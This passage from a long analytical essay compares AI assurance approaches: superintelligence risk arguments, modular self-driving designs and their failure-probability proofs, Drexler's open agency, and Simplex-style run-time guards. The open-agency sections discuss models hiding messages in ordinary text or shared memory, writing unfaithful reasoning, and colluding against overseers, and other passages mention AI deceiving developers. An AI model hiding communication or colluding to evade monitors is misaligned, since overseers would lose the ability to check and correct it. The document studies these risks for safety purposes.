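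The argument can be set out as five premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody can undo a failed attempt to build a superintelligence, so the first attempt has to succeed. *(Disputed)*
2. Tests on weaker AI systems leave too much unknown about how a superintelligence would behave. *(Disputed)*
3. Engineers who cannot test a machine in the conditions that count need to understand it well enough to predict what it will do there. *(Disputed)*
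4. Spacecraft engineers have much of this understanding, because they design or choose each part and know how it works. *(Rarely disputed)*
5. AI developers do not have it, because training produces the model's inner workings and nobody designs them. *(Rarely disputed today)*
6. Therefore, a first attempt at superintelligence with present methods would lack the support that spacecraft engineers have.

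Yudkowsky and Soares write more about understanding and predictive theories than about components, but their comparison with Deep Blue implies the fourth premise, that people understand a machine when they know what each piece is for.

Yudkowsky and Soares's central claim, which *IABIED Book Review* quotes, is that a superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" would kill everyone on Earth. The numbered argument does not establish this, because a system that nobody can assure may still happen to work. To support the claim, they also need reasons to think that a model trained this way would end up with aims that are dangerous to people.

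People who deny the first premise often hope that several superintelligences would police one another, so that one failure need not be final. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this scheme would itself have to work the first time. Carlsmith accepts a slightly different version of the premise, that once developers rely on an AI's good motives to prevent a full loss of control, they can't fail and then try again.

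The two sides disagree more sharply about the second premise. Readers of the 2026 post collected earlier objections to Yudkowsky's argument, including one from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who expects developers to learn a great deal from experiments and from failures that kill nobody. The researcher Sam Marks suggests that AI systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers some chances to correct the problem. One of Yudkowsky's defenders answered that everyone agrees developers will learn something, and that the question is whether they will learn enough. That depends on how well lessons from weaker systems apply to stronger ones, and nobody in the exchange had a way to measure that.

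Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that the lessons will carry over. Physicists who knew only Newton's laws, they point out, would have had a huge record of correct predictions but would still have missed their target if they had sent a cargo to a distant planet at close to the speed of light. Their only warnings would have been small anomalies, such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. Carlsmith cites the Moon landing as a complex task that engineers got right on the first safety-critical try, but NASA had rehearsed most of it. Two months earlier, the Apollo 10 crew had flown a lander to within about 15 kilometres of the surface. That rehearsal was informative because engineers knew the physics of both flights and could calculate what would differ in the last 15 kilometres. A developer who tests a weaker model has no comparable calculation for the step to a stronger one.

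Both sides use examples about a man named Bob to argue about the third premise. Carlsmith is confident that his best friend Bob would not kill him if he had the chance, although Bob has never had the chance and nobody knows in detail how Bob's brain works. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine testing a co-worker, also named Bob, as pretend dictator of a town before making him dictator of a country. Their Bob may behave well in the test only because the townspeople can still overpower him. Carlsmith's example shows that people sometimes predict behaviour in untested conditions without knowing the mechanism. But his confidence rests on long experience of human beings in general, and nobody has that experience of superintelligences. Carlsmith hopes researchers could make up some of the difference, since they can run far more controlled experiments on an AI than on a person.

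Few specialists now contest the fifth premise. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US president, and later the UK Parliament, that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of AI's opaque reasoning. Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies how models work internally, said almost any machine-learning researcher should have known this was false. Yudkowsky and Soares write that Martin Casado, a partner at the firm who had made the same claim to the US Senate, admitted when pressed that it was untrue.

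Yudkowsky and Soares do credit researchers with some progress. In late 2024 the research lab Transluce showed them a small language model that ranked 9.11 as larger than 9.9. The researchers found that some of the most active places inside the model were linked to dates, the September 11 attacks and Bible verses. As a date or a verse, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When they suppressed the activity linked to dates and verses, the model answered correctly. Yudkowsky applauded, but he pointed out that anyone could have fixed such a bug in a five-line program. He and Soares guess that the field is between a fiftieth and a five-thousandth of the way to what it needs. Still, the demonstration shows that researchers can sometimes find and remove a particular influence on a model's answer.

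### Carlsmith's three routes to transparency

Carlsmith agrees that opacity makes the problem harder, but he does not treat it as permanent. He describes three routes to transparent AI systems: building them out of opaque parts, making the networks themselves less opaque, and replacing machine learning with something else.

Carlsmith calls the first route open agency. Developers would join trained models into a larger system whose plans and reasoning people can read, as they can read a company's memos without seeing inside anyone's head. The most prominent current version relies on the written reasoning that many AI models produce before they answer. Carlsmith also cites a 2023 proposal by Eric Drexler for combining many narrower, task-focused systems. The case against end-to-end training still applies to each model, but open agency aims to restore declared interfaces between models.

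A readable text interface helps only if everything important goes through it. Carlsmith notes that a model's written reasoning is already often an unfaithful account of what drives its answer. Models might also hide messages to one another in ordinary-looking text or in a shared memory. Spacecraft engineers also have to find undeclared influences, such as a vibrating bracket, but models might try to avoid detection. Developers could have another program paraphrase the text to destroy hidden messages, and test whether changing the written reasoning changes what the system does. They could also use only models too weak to plot, which Carlsmith compares to a company staffed entirely by copies of GPT-4.

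Carlsmith is less hopeful about cost, because a developer can probably reach a given level of ability faster and more cheaply by optimising the whole system end to end and letting its parts share an opaque memory. His best guess is that open agency will eventually carry a significant "tax". He thinks the tax may sometimes be worth accepting, partly because customers may also want systems they can inspect and steer, and partly because even occasional, expensive work from a trusted AI could help researchers solve the rest of the problem.

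Interpretability research tries to make the networks themselves less opaque. It directly challenges the case against end-to-end training, since a layer with no assigned function might still contain working parts that researchers can identify and test. Carlsmith worries that, in practice, researchers are very far from an account complete enough to show that they have missed nothing important. His more basic worry is that some of what a network computes may have no explanation shorter than the computation itself, and that a superhuman system may think in concepts people cannot grasp. He expects AI systems to do much of the research because it gives quick feedback on whether an idea works, and he thinks even partial success would be useful.

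The remaining route, a new paradigm, would replace machine learning with a method whose designers understand the system because they designed it. The AI company Conjecture has a similar aim. *On Carcinogenic Complexity, Software Senescence and Cognitive Provenance*, its plan for 2025 and beyond, also describes today's AI as more "grown" than "written", and the company wants to treat AI as a software problem. Carlsmith points out that no alternative today comes close to the power of machine learning. Developers might not need one until they are ready to build superintelligence, and by then AI systems doing research might have found it. He considers this much the most speculative of the routes, and says it offers very little guidance for building safer AI in the near term.

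## The case for separate learned modules with designed interfaces

Developers can avoid much of this trouble by choosing the parts before training. They give each learned part one job that a person can name and have it output results that people can read. A part can be as opaque inside as any other network, because the four conditions need to hold only between parts. Makers of self-driving systems have taken this approach furthest.

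### How a modular car divides the work

Most modular driving systems separate perception, planning and control. Perception turns camera, radar and other signals into an explicit description of the car's surroundings. *Autonomous decisions* (Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz, 2024) calls this description the sensing state. It lists other road users with their positions and measurements, along with obstacles, the structure of the road and the paths open to the car. The planner uses this list to make a decision, and the control software carries it out.

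An engineer can test perception without running the planner, by comparing perception's list with measurements from a more accurate instrument. Another engineer can test the planner without a camera or a real cyclist, by giving it an invented list in which a cyclist swerves into the lane. If developers later retrain perception on snowy roads, the planner's test results remain valid, as the actuator's did after a change of pump, provided the new lists stay within the agreed accuracy.

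Mobileye uses separate AI models for sensing, planning and acting, and calls this compound AI, a term for any AI system that combines several specialised components. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz also apply the term to ChatGPT. When a user asks it to multiply 3,456 by 3,678, the language model writes a short program, runs it, and puts the result into a sentence. An ordinary program does the arithmetic, so nobody needs to check whether the network learned to multiply.

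Mobileye sells its Mobileye Drive system to carmakers and plans to start its own robotaxi service in a US city in 2027, according to Popa (2026), *Mobileye to launch its own US robotaxi service in 2027*. Volkswagen is testing driverless vans with Mobileye technology in Hamburg with a preselected group of passengers, according to Motor1's *Volkswagen trasforma l’ID. Buzz in un robotaxi modulare con 26 sensori*.

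GM has a looser design. One set of encoders, networks that turn sensor signals into lists of numbers, serves the whole system, and GM trains it end to end. Decoders translate the numbers into outputs people can read, such as a map and the tracks of nearby vehicles. The planner, which chooses the car's path, receives both these outputs and the encoders' untranslated numbers. Guardrails then check the path against physics, drivable space and safety margins. GM says the readable outputs make it easier for engineers to test components and find the source of a fault. But engineers can conclude less from these outputs than from Mobileye's sensing state, because something in the untranslated numbers could cause a planning error even when the map is correct. GM intends to derive all its driving products from this one system, from basic driver assistance to driverless cars, but in its post it doesn't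 name any car on sale that uses the system.

### The 2016 result, step by step

The best-known mathematical argument for modular driving systems comes from a 2016 paper by Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, whose employer sells such systems. They ask how many examples a developer needs before claiming that a car almost never fails. Each example is a situation drawn at random from those the car will meet, and ε is the highest acceptable probability of failure on one example.

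Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua first consider a single end-to-end system and a tester who only has to distinguish a system that fails with probability ε from one that fails twice as often. The worse system fails on average once in 1/(2ε) examples, so a tester who looks at far fewer will probably see no failures from either and cannot tell them apart. Validation alone therefore takes on the order of 1/ε examples, and they expect training to take several orders of magnitude more.

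They then look inside a modular system. The car hits another vehicle through a perception error only if two things happen together: the car fails to detect a vehicle (z₁), and that vehicle is in a dangerous position (z₂). The probability of this failure, g, is

P(g) = P(z₂) × P(z₁ given z₂)

Measuring the last factor directly would require many dangerous situations, which are rare. So Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assume that the car is no more likely to miss a vehicle in a dangerous position than a vehicle anywhere in view. Vehicles just ahead are close and easier to see, and strange ones, such as farm machinery, turn up beside the road far more often than in the car's path. With this assumption,

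P(g) ≤ P(z₂) × P(z₁)

and every vehicle in every image now counts as evidence about P(z₁).

Designers can make an accident depend on more coincidences, for instance by adding a radar that detects vehicles separately from the camera. If an accident needs T events to happen together, and the earlier events make each later one at most c times as likely as usual, then

P(g) ≤ cᵀ × P(z₁) × P(z₂) × … × P(z_T)

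Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call this condition approximate independence. In their example, three events each have a probability of one in a million and c is 1.1, which gives a bound of about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸.

The modular tester only has to show that each event has a probability below one in a million. If an event never occurs in m examples, its probability is below 4 ln(1/δ)/m with confidence 1 − δ. Bounding three events at once with 95% confidence replaces 1/δ with 3/0.05, or 60, so about 16.4 million examples are enough to establish all three limits. Testing the whole car against a limit of 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ would take around 10¹⁸ examples. Adding a fourth event of the same kind would require roughly 900,000 times as many examples for the whole-system tester, but only about 7% more for the modular tester. The end-to-end approach can therefore need exponentially more data as the number of events grows.

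### What the proof assumes

Almost all of the saving comes from the assumption about c, which the 16.4 million examples do not test. Suppose z₁ is a miss by the camera and z₂ is a miss by the radar. To check that the radar still misses only about one vehicle in a million when the camera has missed it, a tester needs about a million camera misses. Those occur once in a million examples, so the check takes about 10¹² examples. Engineers therefore have to justify c from their knowledge of the sensors, much as the designers of the imaginary telescope had to know whether sunlight affected both the structure and the star tracker.

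Even a small dependence between camera and radar misses can make joint misses much more common. If one camera miss in a thousand happens in heavy spray that also makes the radar miss, the two miss together once in a billion examples instead of once in a trillion. The assumption about dangerous positions can also fail, since a lorry lying on its side across the lane is both hard to recognise and directly ahead.

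Mobileye relies on a similar assumption when it combines whole subsystems. In slides for investors, the company says that if each system fails with probability at most ε, and the failures are independent, the combined system's error is of order ε². A majority vote among three systems fails only if at least two of them fail, which has a probability of at most 3ε². If ε is one in ten thousand, this bound is three in a hundred million. But if all three systems learned from the same faulty labels, the probability could be close to one in ten thousand.

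The other assumption concerns the whole car. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua list its possible kinds of failure, g₁ to g_k, and show that

P(car fails) ≤ 2 × [P(g₁) + … + P(g_k)] + P(car fails although no listed failure occurs)

provided that the car avoids every listed failure at least half the time. They take the last term to be close to zero and give a sudden tyre explosion as an example of what it covers. But it also covers any accident that the designers did not think to list, and any accident in which every module does its job and the combination still goes wrong. Nothing in the tests of the modules limits that term. Engineers who wanted to limit it by driving alone would be back to needing 1/ε examples.

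The proof depends on what testers can observe, and it would also work for modules that developers had trained together, as long as each module's output kept its stated meaning. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz (2024) make use of this in describing an end-to-end network with two outputs, one for driving commands and one for the sensing state. The second output teaches the network to detect a tractor on the verge, which would otherwise affect its training only on the rare occasions when a tractor was in the way. They suspect that Tesla, which advertises its system as end to end, has such an output, because Tesla's display shows drivers the objects around the car. The sensing output reduces the data needed for training, but it helps a tester less, because the network may list the tractor correctly and then steer without using the list.

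Later theory also finds that intermediate labels help, but suggests the gain is smaller and less dependable. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) considers models that reach an answer in T steps by applying the same learned rule each time. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) shows that when a learner sees every step, the number of examples it needs does not grow with T, for any family of rules of limited complexity. When it sees only final answers, the number grows at most in proportion to T, and for some families it does grow that fast. The difference in computation can be larger. According to *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026), learning from final answers is computationally hard for some simple models that are easy to train when the learner sees every step.

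The 2025 paper also constructs two-step tasks where having to learn the first step is a disadvantage, because every possible first step leads to the same final answer. A learner that only has to get the answer right needs no examples, while one that must learn the first step can need arbitrarily many. Similarly, a driving company would need extra examples to train a perception module to label every object in view, including thousands that could never affect the car.

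### How long a fleet takes to find rare cases

Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz describe the choice between designs as a trade-off between bias and variance. A system has bias if its design cannot represent everything that matters, and variance if it fits its training examples but goes wrong on new ones. A planner that reads only a sensing state has some bias, because it cannot react to anything the sensing state leaves out. An end-to-end network can use the whole image, but its developers need far more data to reduce the variance. They admit that the contrast is not clean, because a network small enough for a car's computer has bias too, and a modular car can include an extra subsystem that skips the sensing state. They cite Waymo's driverless cars as evidence that the bias of an engineered system can be small enough. Mobileye is also adding a slower layer that reasons about context, separate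 from the fast decisions that keep the car safe, according to Schwiger (2026), in *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems*.

To illustrate "far more data", they imagine a car that fails once in a million hours, whose maker wants it to fail once in ten million, the target that Mobileye discusses with carmakers. All the failures come from 1,000 rare situations, or corner cases, each with a probability of one in a billion per hour. A million cars each drive for an hour a day and record every failure. The maker fixes each case perfectly as soon as it appears, without creating new ones, and must fix 900 to reach the target.

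At first the fleet meets one case a day. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz assume that this continues, and conclude that 900 fixes take "around 3 years" (900 days is about two and a half). But every fix leaves fewer cases to meet. With 500 left, one turns up only every two days, and the wait for the last one is almost ten days. When k cases remain, the average wait is 1,000/k days, so the total is

1,000 × (1/1,000 + 1/999 + … + 1/101) ≈ 2,298 days

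or about 6.3 years. Another tenfold improvement would take roughly another six years. A fleet ten times as large would do the same work in a tenth of the time.

The answer depends heavily on how the failures are spread, which Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz say nobody knows. In the next table, the fleet and the starting rate of one failure per million hours stay the same, and only the number of cases changes.

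| Corner cases at the start | Probability of each, per hour | Average time to fix 90% of them |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10 million | 19 days |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 2,298 days, or 6.3 years |
| 100,000 | 1 in 100 billion | about 630 years |

Modular cars have corner cases too, so the calculation favours them only where a module can learn about a danger before it arises. Suppose a strange vehicle appears beside the road 1,000 times as often as in front of the car. Developers who record every vehicle that perception misses, wherever it is, would find the 900 cases in a little over two days. They would need a way to notice the misses, because a driver has no reason to intervene when the system fails to detect a tractor on the verge. Mobileye says it has an automatic process that produces the correct sensing state for recorded drives. This approach doesn't help with cases that concern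 behaviour, such as two drivers who each wave the other through.

Modular designers also write a good deal of ordinary code to join the parts, and bugs in that code can cause accidents. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz reply that end-to-end developers write such code too, but use it to prepare the training data. Tesla, for example, had to remove examples of human drivers rolling through stop signs so that the network would not copy them. Engineers have established methods for finding mistakes in a program, and Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz think mistakes in choosing data may be harder to find.

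### Services and open agency

Some researchers want to divide general-purpose AI in the same way. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019) questions the usual picture of a superintelligence as a single mind pursuing its own goals. He expects general ability to come from a large collection of AI services, including the service of developing new ones. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time. In Drexler's example, a translation service could become better than every human translator and still do nothing except translate.

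Drexler wants each system to be limited from outside, through what it receives and what it may do. He does not object to end-to-end training of a single service, and he does not expect deep learning to become transparent. He argues that broad abilities are best built by joining well-focused ones, and that structure comes from putting components together rather than from dividing a unitary system afterwards.

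In Drexler's later proposal for open agency, generative models propose several different plans, other models criticise the plans and help people choose, and task-focused agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps, within a budget and a schedule. A company building a factory, for example, would discard most of the plans and reject any that were poorly explained. The model that wrote a plan would not carry it out, and monitors could stop the work between steps. Because these roles limit authority rather than ability, a very capable model could fill any of them.

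Drexler would not require separate modules for a car. He lists driving and board games among the narrow tasks that a single agent may do efficiently and without trouble, because they need fast decisions. Mobileye, however, insists on modules for driving. Drexler mainly worries about a system that makes and pursues secret plans, which a driving network is unlikely to do, while Mobileye worries about a system that misses a lorry once in ten million hours.

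The arithmetic of approximate independence also applies to open agency. Suppose a planning model proposes a dangerous plan once in 100 attempts, and each of two critics misses one dangerous plan in 100. If the critics' mistakes are independent, a dangerous plan gets through once in a million attempts. If the critics are copies of one model and miss the same plans, it gets through once in 10,000. Drexler calls for diverse and independent critics for this kind of reason, but developers who train their models on much the same text may struggle to supply them. A carmaker can count the vehicles its system misses, but nobody has a reliable figure for how often a critic misses a dangerous plan.

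A sceptic can also object that planning a large project takes general intelligence, so the danger moves into the planning role. Drexler answers that a planner without the power to act, whose plans other systems check, is easier to control than an agent that does everything. This holds only as long as the systems do not collude against the people in charge, and Drexler argues that such collusion is fragile and easy to disrupt. His 2019 report warns that AI services could still help people build dangerous agents, and calls for more study of how to prevent agent-like behaviour from emerging among the services.

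### Symbolic world models as interfaces

Open agency leaves the interface as readable text, which is too imprecise for a machine that moves. Xi Zheng and 13 colleagues propose a stricter interface in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, their research agenda for cars, drones and robots that use large general-purpose models. They would let such a model interpret sensor data but not control the machine directly. The model would fill in a symbolic world model, an explicit record of objects, their properties and the relations between them, which the planning software would use. In one example, a drone looking for a place to land turns its camera images into a description of the scene with probabilities attached, and a separate reasoning step uses the description to judge whether landing is safe.

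The sensing state is a world model of this kind, but Zheng and colleagues want the interface to specify much more than a list of objects. It would fix units and coordinate systems, as an interface control document does, and also define the vocabulary of objects, how long each entry stays valid, and what the system reports when it cannot determine something. A report of a pedestrian should also include the evidence for it, a measure of uncertainty, and the conditions in which the report is reliable. When those conditions do not hold, perception should report "unknown" rather than its best guess.

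They would write these terms as contracts. A perception contract might promise a position error below some limit, assuming a clean lens and daylight. Zheng and colleagues stress that writing a contract guarantees nothing by itself, and that for learned components many of the promises will have to be statistical. If engineers can show that a retrained component meets the old contract, they need not verify the whole system again, which would restore the last of the four conditions.

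Test engineers could also use the record. They could vary the objects and events in a scene, such as where a pedestrian steps out and what blocks the driver's view, and count the combinations they had tried. Zheng and colleagues consider this better evidence than counting activated neurons, because safety rules concern pedestrians and distances, not neurons.

The proposal depends on the record being accurate, which Zheng and colleagues list among the problems still to solve. If perception leaves a pedestrian out of the record, the planner can satisfy its contract and follow a path proven clear of every listed object, yet still hit the pedestrian. Perception can also record an uncertain relation as definite, which hides the uncertainty from the planner. Zheng and colleagues want interfaces to pass on uncertainty for this reason, but a component can attach uncertainty only to something it has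 detected. They therefore add a guard that can hand control to a verified controller.

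## The case for guarding a learned component instead of trusting it

A guard uses the commands from a learned component and measurements of the machine, so it does not need readable interfaces inside the system it protects. Engineers can therefore put one around a planner or around a single network that turns camera images into steering commands. Bloomfield and Rushby build their "dependability perspective" on guards of this kind.

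Engineers claim assurance credit for a component when they use its reliability as a premise in the safety case. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, would claim little or no credit for the learned component and rely instead on guards that engineers can assure by conventional means. They call this aim "safe use of AI". People who take the trustworthiness perspective aim for "safe AI". They want credit for the network itself, so they work on its training data and tests and study its internal workings. Bloomfield and Rushby consider it intrinsically difficult to make an opaque model trustworthy, and say that trying to do so "typically provides little credible assurance".

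Most systems fall between the extremes, depending on how much of the system is AI. A self-driving car has plenty of conventional engineering around its neural networks. A logistics system built around AI has a single purpose, so engineers can still list the possible harms, and they can work out how reliable it has to be. When a system is almost entirely a language model, with little software around it, developers tend to add safeguards by training the model further. Bloomfield and Rushby expect these safeguards to remain imperfect, because such a model has a huge number of defects, each of them rare. General-purpose agents are the furthest toward the AI end, and it is hard even to say what a correct result would be for them.

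### The Simplex architecture

The standard design for a guard is the Simplex architecture, devised by the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues. A high-performance controller, which can be a neural network of any size, normally runs the machine. A fallback controller does the same job less well, but it is simple enough for engineers to test exhaustively and verify. A monitor applies a switching rule that determines which of them is in charge. *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018), which applies the design to drones under cyberattack, explains that Simplex is meant to tolerate faults, not to avoid all of them. The cycle repeats many times a second:

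1. Sensors send the machine's state, such as its speed and position, to both controllers.
2. Each controller calculates its own command.
3. The monitor calculates whether the machine will stay within limits from which the fallback controller can keep it safe.
4. If it will, the high-performance controller's command goes through unchanged. If not, the fallback controller takes over.

The monitor has to look ahead, because a machine can be doomed before it breaks any rule. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything, so it is in what they call the constraint set, the states that satisfy the safety rule at this moment. It is outside the safe set, the smaller collection of states from which the controller can keep satisfying the rule for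 ever. In symbols, a machine whose state x is in the safe set C_S at time t₀ must stay there:

x(t₀) ∈ C_S ⇒ x(t) ∈ C_S for all t ≥ t₀

Suppose a slower car approaches a wall at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), its brakes can slow it by 8 metres per second every second, and the monitor checks it ten times a second. Braking to a stop takes 20² / (2 × 8), or 25 metres, but the network might accelerate until the next check. If the engine can add 3 metres per second every second, the car covers another 2 metres in that time and reaches 20.3 metres per second. It then needs 25.8 metres to stop, so the monitor must switch to braking while the wall is at least 27.8 metres away.

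Nothing in that calculation refers to the network, so the guard can meet the four conditions that the network fails. It has its own requirement, engineers can test it alone by feeding it bad commands, it has a declared interface, and its verification stays valid when the network changes. Hobbs and colleagues say that engineers need not reverify the guard when the main controller changes, and that verifying it gets no harder as that controller grows more complex.

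The calculation depends on the brakes. On a wet road where they slow the car by only 4 metres per second every second, a car that switched at 27.8 metres would hit the wall at about 52 km/h. Hobbs and colleagues warn that guarantees derived from a model become invalid when the real machine differs significantly from it, and suggest using models that include the uncertainty. A designer who always assumed a wet road would set the switch at 53.5 metres, and on dry days the car would brake much earlier than it needed to.

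Researchers have adapted the design to interfere less. Hobbs and colleagues describe filters that alter an unsafe command only as much as safety requires, instead of handing over control completely. In traditional Simplex, once the monitor switches to the fallback controller, it never switches back. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, added a way to switch back and to retrain the network during operation, and tested it on a ground rover crossing an obstacle field and on a controller for an artificial pancreas. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, used run-time checks instead of verifying the fallback controller in advance. In one of their case studies, neural networks controlled groups of F-16 fighters without collisions, although the controllers occasionally issued unsafe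 commands.

### Guards in aircraft

The clearest success in service is the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the US Air Force began fitting in autumn 2014. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. The system then rolled the wings level and pulled up. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

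The rescue is good evidence that a guard can take over a fast aircraft at the right moment, but it is little evidence of how a neural network fails, because that guard was watching a human. The guard also had an easier job than many. The ground stays still and engineers can map it in advance, so a system that prevents a crash into it does not have to recognise anything. Even so, development took decades. In *Trustworthy Autonomy Development & Flight Demonstration*, NASA's Mark Skoog shows a research timeline that starts in 1980 and later extends from fighters to small drones and light aircraft. He outlines the method as predicting the escape routes and the threat, determining whether evasion is necessary, and evading.

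The standards body ASTM International issued a standard for such guards in 2017. F3269 is a practice for safely bounding the flight behaviour of unmanned aircraft that contain "complex functions". Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) treats a learned component as one of these functions and accepts that it may still contain surprises. Run-time monitors look for unsafe or unexpected behaviour and switch the aircraft to a safe alternative when they detect it, so that the surprises do not affect safety.

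Cofer, in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes a demonstration, based on the standard, in which Collins Aerospace used a neural network for aircraft taxiing. The demonstration system had several kinds of monitor and stayed safe despite defects in the network. Taxiing is a favourable case for a guard because an aircraft on the ground can usually stop.

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (2022) analyses the hazards of having a neural network fly one aircraft in formation with another. A guard would prevent collisions and keep the aircraft inside a set area. The test plan limited flights to two aircraft, daylight, and scenarios the team had already simulated, with a human pilot ready to take control at any time. The team would also test the guard with a scripted controller in place of the network, so that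 it could check the guard without waiting for the network to make a mistake. Ancel et al. (2024) describe tests of a similar arrangement for drones in cities. The safety functions run independently of an unassured autopilot and can start an emergency procedure automatically or through the pilot.

Guards appeal to military engineers partly because neural networks look so hard to certify without them. Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023) write in *Bridging the Gap* that complexity and possible continued learning make neural-network control "difficult or impossible to certify" under the US military's airworthiness criteria. They instead base their certification argument on a network with a guard. Hobbs and colleagues call run-time assurance a near-term path to certification, but add that it does not replace the need for some confidence in the main controller.

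### What a guard adds to reliability

Suppose a learned component fails once in 1,000 demands, which is weak assurance on Bloomfield and Rushby's scale, and a guard misses one failure in 1,000. If the two are independent, the system fails when both do:

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in a million

Two weak parts have produced a system with modest assurance. The result depends on independence, and the usual threat to independence is common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats several supposedly independent parts at once. Fog might hide a pedestrian from the component's camera and from the guard's camera too. Let p be the component's failure rate, q the guard's ordinary miss rate, and β the share of the component's failures whose cause also defeats the guard. Then

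P(system fails) = p × [β + (1 − β) × q]

If β is 1%, this gives 0.001 × [0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001], or about 11 in a million. Ten of those eleven failures come from shared causes and one from coincidence. The next table gives the results for other values of β, and for a guard whose ordinary miss rate is a thousand times lower.

| Share of component failures that also defeat the guard | System failures per million demands, if the guard otherwise misses 1 in 1,000 | If it otherwise misses 1 in a million |
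|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.001 |
| 0.1% | 2 | 1 |
| 1% | 11 | 10 |
| 10% | 101 | 100 |

With β at 1%, the far better guard removes about one failure in eleven. Engineers would gain much more by identifying conditions, such as fog, that make both the component and its guard fail, and giving the guard a sensor that still works in them, such as radar.

Engineers need many tests to measure β. To be 95% confident that the guard misses fewer than 1% of the component's failures, they need to see it catch about 300 failures in a row, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. At one failure per 1,000 demands, that takes 300,000 demands. To support the original claim of one miss in 1,000, they need about 3,000 failures, or 3 million demands, which is as many as they would need to test the whole system directly against one failure in a million. They can produce failures faster in simulation or by inserting faults,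 but these count only if they resemble the real ones. As with Mobileye's camera and radar, the case for independence has to come mostly from the design.

If engineers give the learned component no credit, they have to set p to 1 in the formula, and the guard has to meet the one-in-a-million target alone. That is feasible for the car and the wall, where they can prove that the fallback works whatever the network does, as long as the brakes and sensors perform as assumed. For guards without such a proof, giving the component a little credit helps a great deal, but then retraining matters again, because a new version of the network may raise p or β even though the guard's own tests remain valid.

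### When the guard has to recognise things

The monitor in the wall example needed the distance to the wall, and on a real road some system has to detect what is ahead. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that perception is difficult without AI, so a car's guard may need machine learning too. A supporter of the trustworthiness perspective can then ask what the guard adds, since engineers must now justify two opaque networks instead of one.

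Bloomfield and Rushby's reply is partly diversity, meaning that the guard's software should differ from the software it checks. They also want research on AI checkers that are demonstrably more reliable than the systems they monitor. The guard can also have a narrower task. A planner must identify the object ahead as a cyclist and predict what she will do next, while a guard may only need to detect that something solid is in the way. A laser scanner can often do that with much less learning. Diversity reduces β but doesn't eliminate it, because the guard and the system it checks can still fail together, as the camera and radar can in heavy spray.

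Another reply, suggested by Bloomfield and Rushby, is to divide the operational design domain (the set of conditions under which a system is meant to work) into much smaller ones. A guard for a dry motorway in daylight has far fewer things to recognise than a guard for all roads, and engineers can test it more thoroughly. The car then needs a reliable way to tell when it has left its domain. A clock, a map and a rain sensor would reveal some departures, but none of them would detect an unexpected cyclist on the motorway.

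Some AI outputs are also easier to check than to produce. Finding a good delivery schedule for 200 vans is hard, but an ordinary program can confirm that every parcel has a van, no van is overloaded and no driver works too long. Where no such test exists, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest running several copies of a model on slightly different inputs, for instance to detect bias. For many uses of general-purpose models, neither option is available, and the filters around those models are usually also learned.

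Designers can also undo the benefit of a guard by making it depend on the component it guards. The guard in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, for example, is a Simplex layer beneath the symbolic world model. If its monitor read only that model, it would miss every pedestrian that perception left out, and β for those failures would be 100%. The monitor needs some information about the outside world that does not come through perception.

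### Harm that nobody can reverse

A fallback controller needs a safe state within reach. The F-16 could climb into open sky, and a car can usually stop. Bloomfield and Rushby extend this idea from the machine to society, which can adapt and become more resilient to AI failures. But they accept that resilience, the ability to absorb damage and recover, does not address irreversible harm. If a model explains to someone how to make a biological weapon, a guard cannot take the information back afterward.

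For threats to human existence, Bloomfield and Rushby say that even a low probability calls for "massive assurance". Their own scale suggests a limit of about one failure in a trillion. If the component fails once in 1,000 demands, the guard could miss at most one in a billion of those failures, including misses from causes it shares with the component, and no test programme could show that. They conclude that the real response to such a threat would lie outside the system, and give "coordinated destructive resistance" as an example.

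They also wrote in October 2025 that these threats are remote because current technology is far from real intelligence. They would rather regulators focused on systems slightly more capable than today's and on the people who use them. Yudkowsky and Soares, who do not expect people to win such a fight, would reject destructive resistance as a plan.

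## The case for finding or training separate parts inside a network

A guard cannot retract a dangerous explanation once a model has given it, but a developer who knew which part of the model held the dangerous knowledge could delete that part before release. Engineers could also examine the parts that matter most for safety, as they would an actuator. Some researchers look for such parts in existing networks, and others change the training so that parts form.

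Single neurons make poor parts because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A likely cause is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns inside a network that each represent a concept. They also look for circuits, which are sets of connected features that perform a computation.

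### Features and attribution graphs

A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that researchers train to find features in a finished one. At a chosen layer of the main network, the activations form a list of numbers x. The autoencoder turns x into a much longer list f, then tries to rebuild x from f:

f = ReLU(Ax + b)

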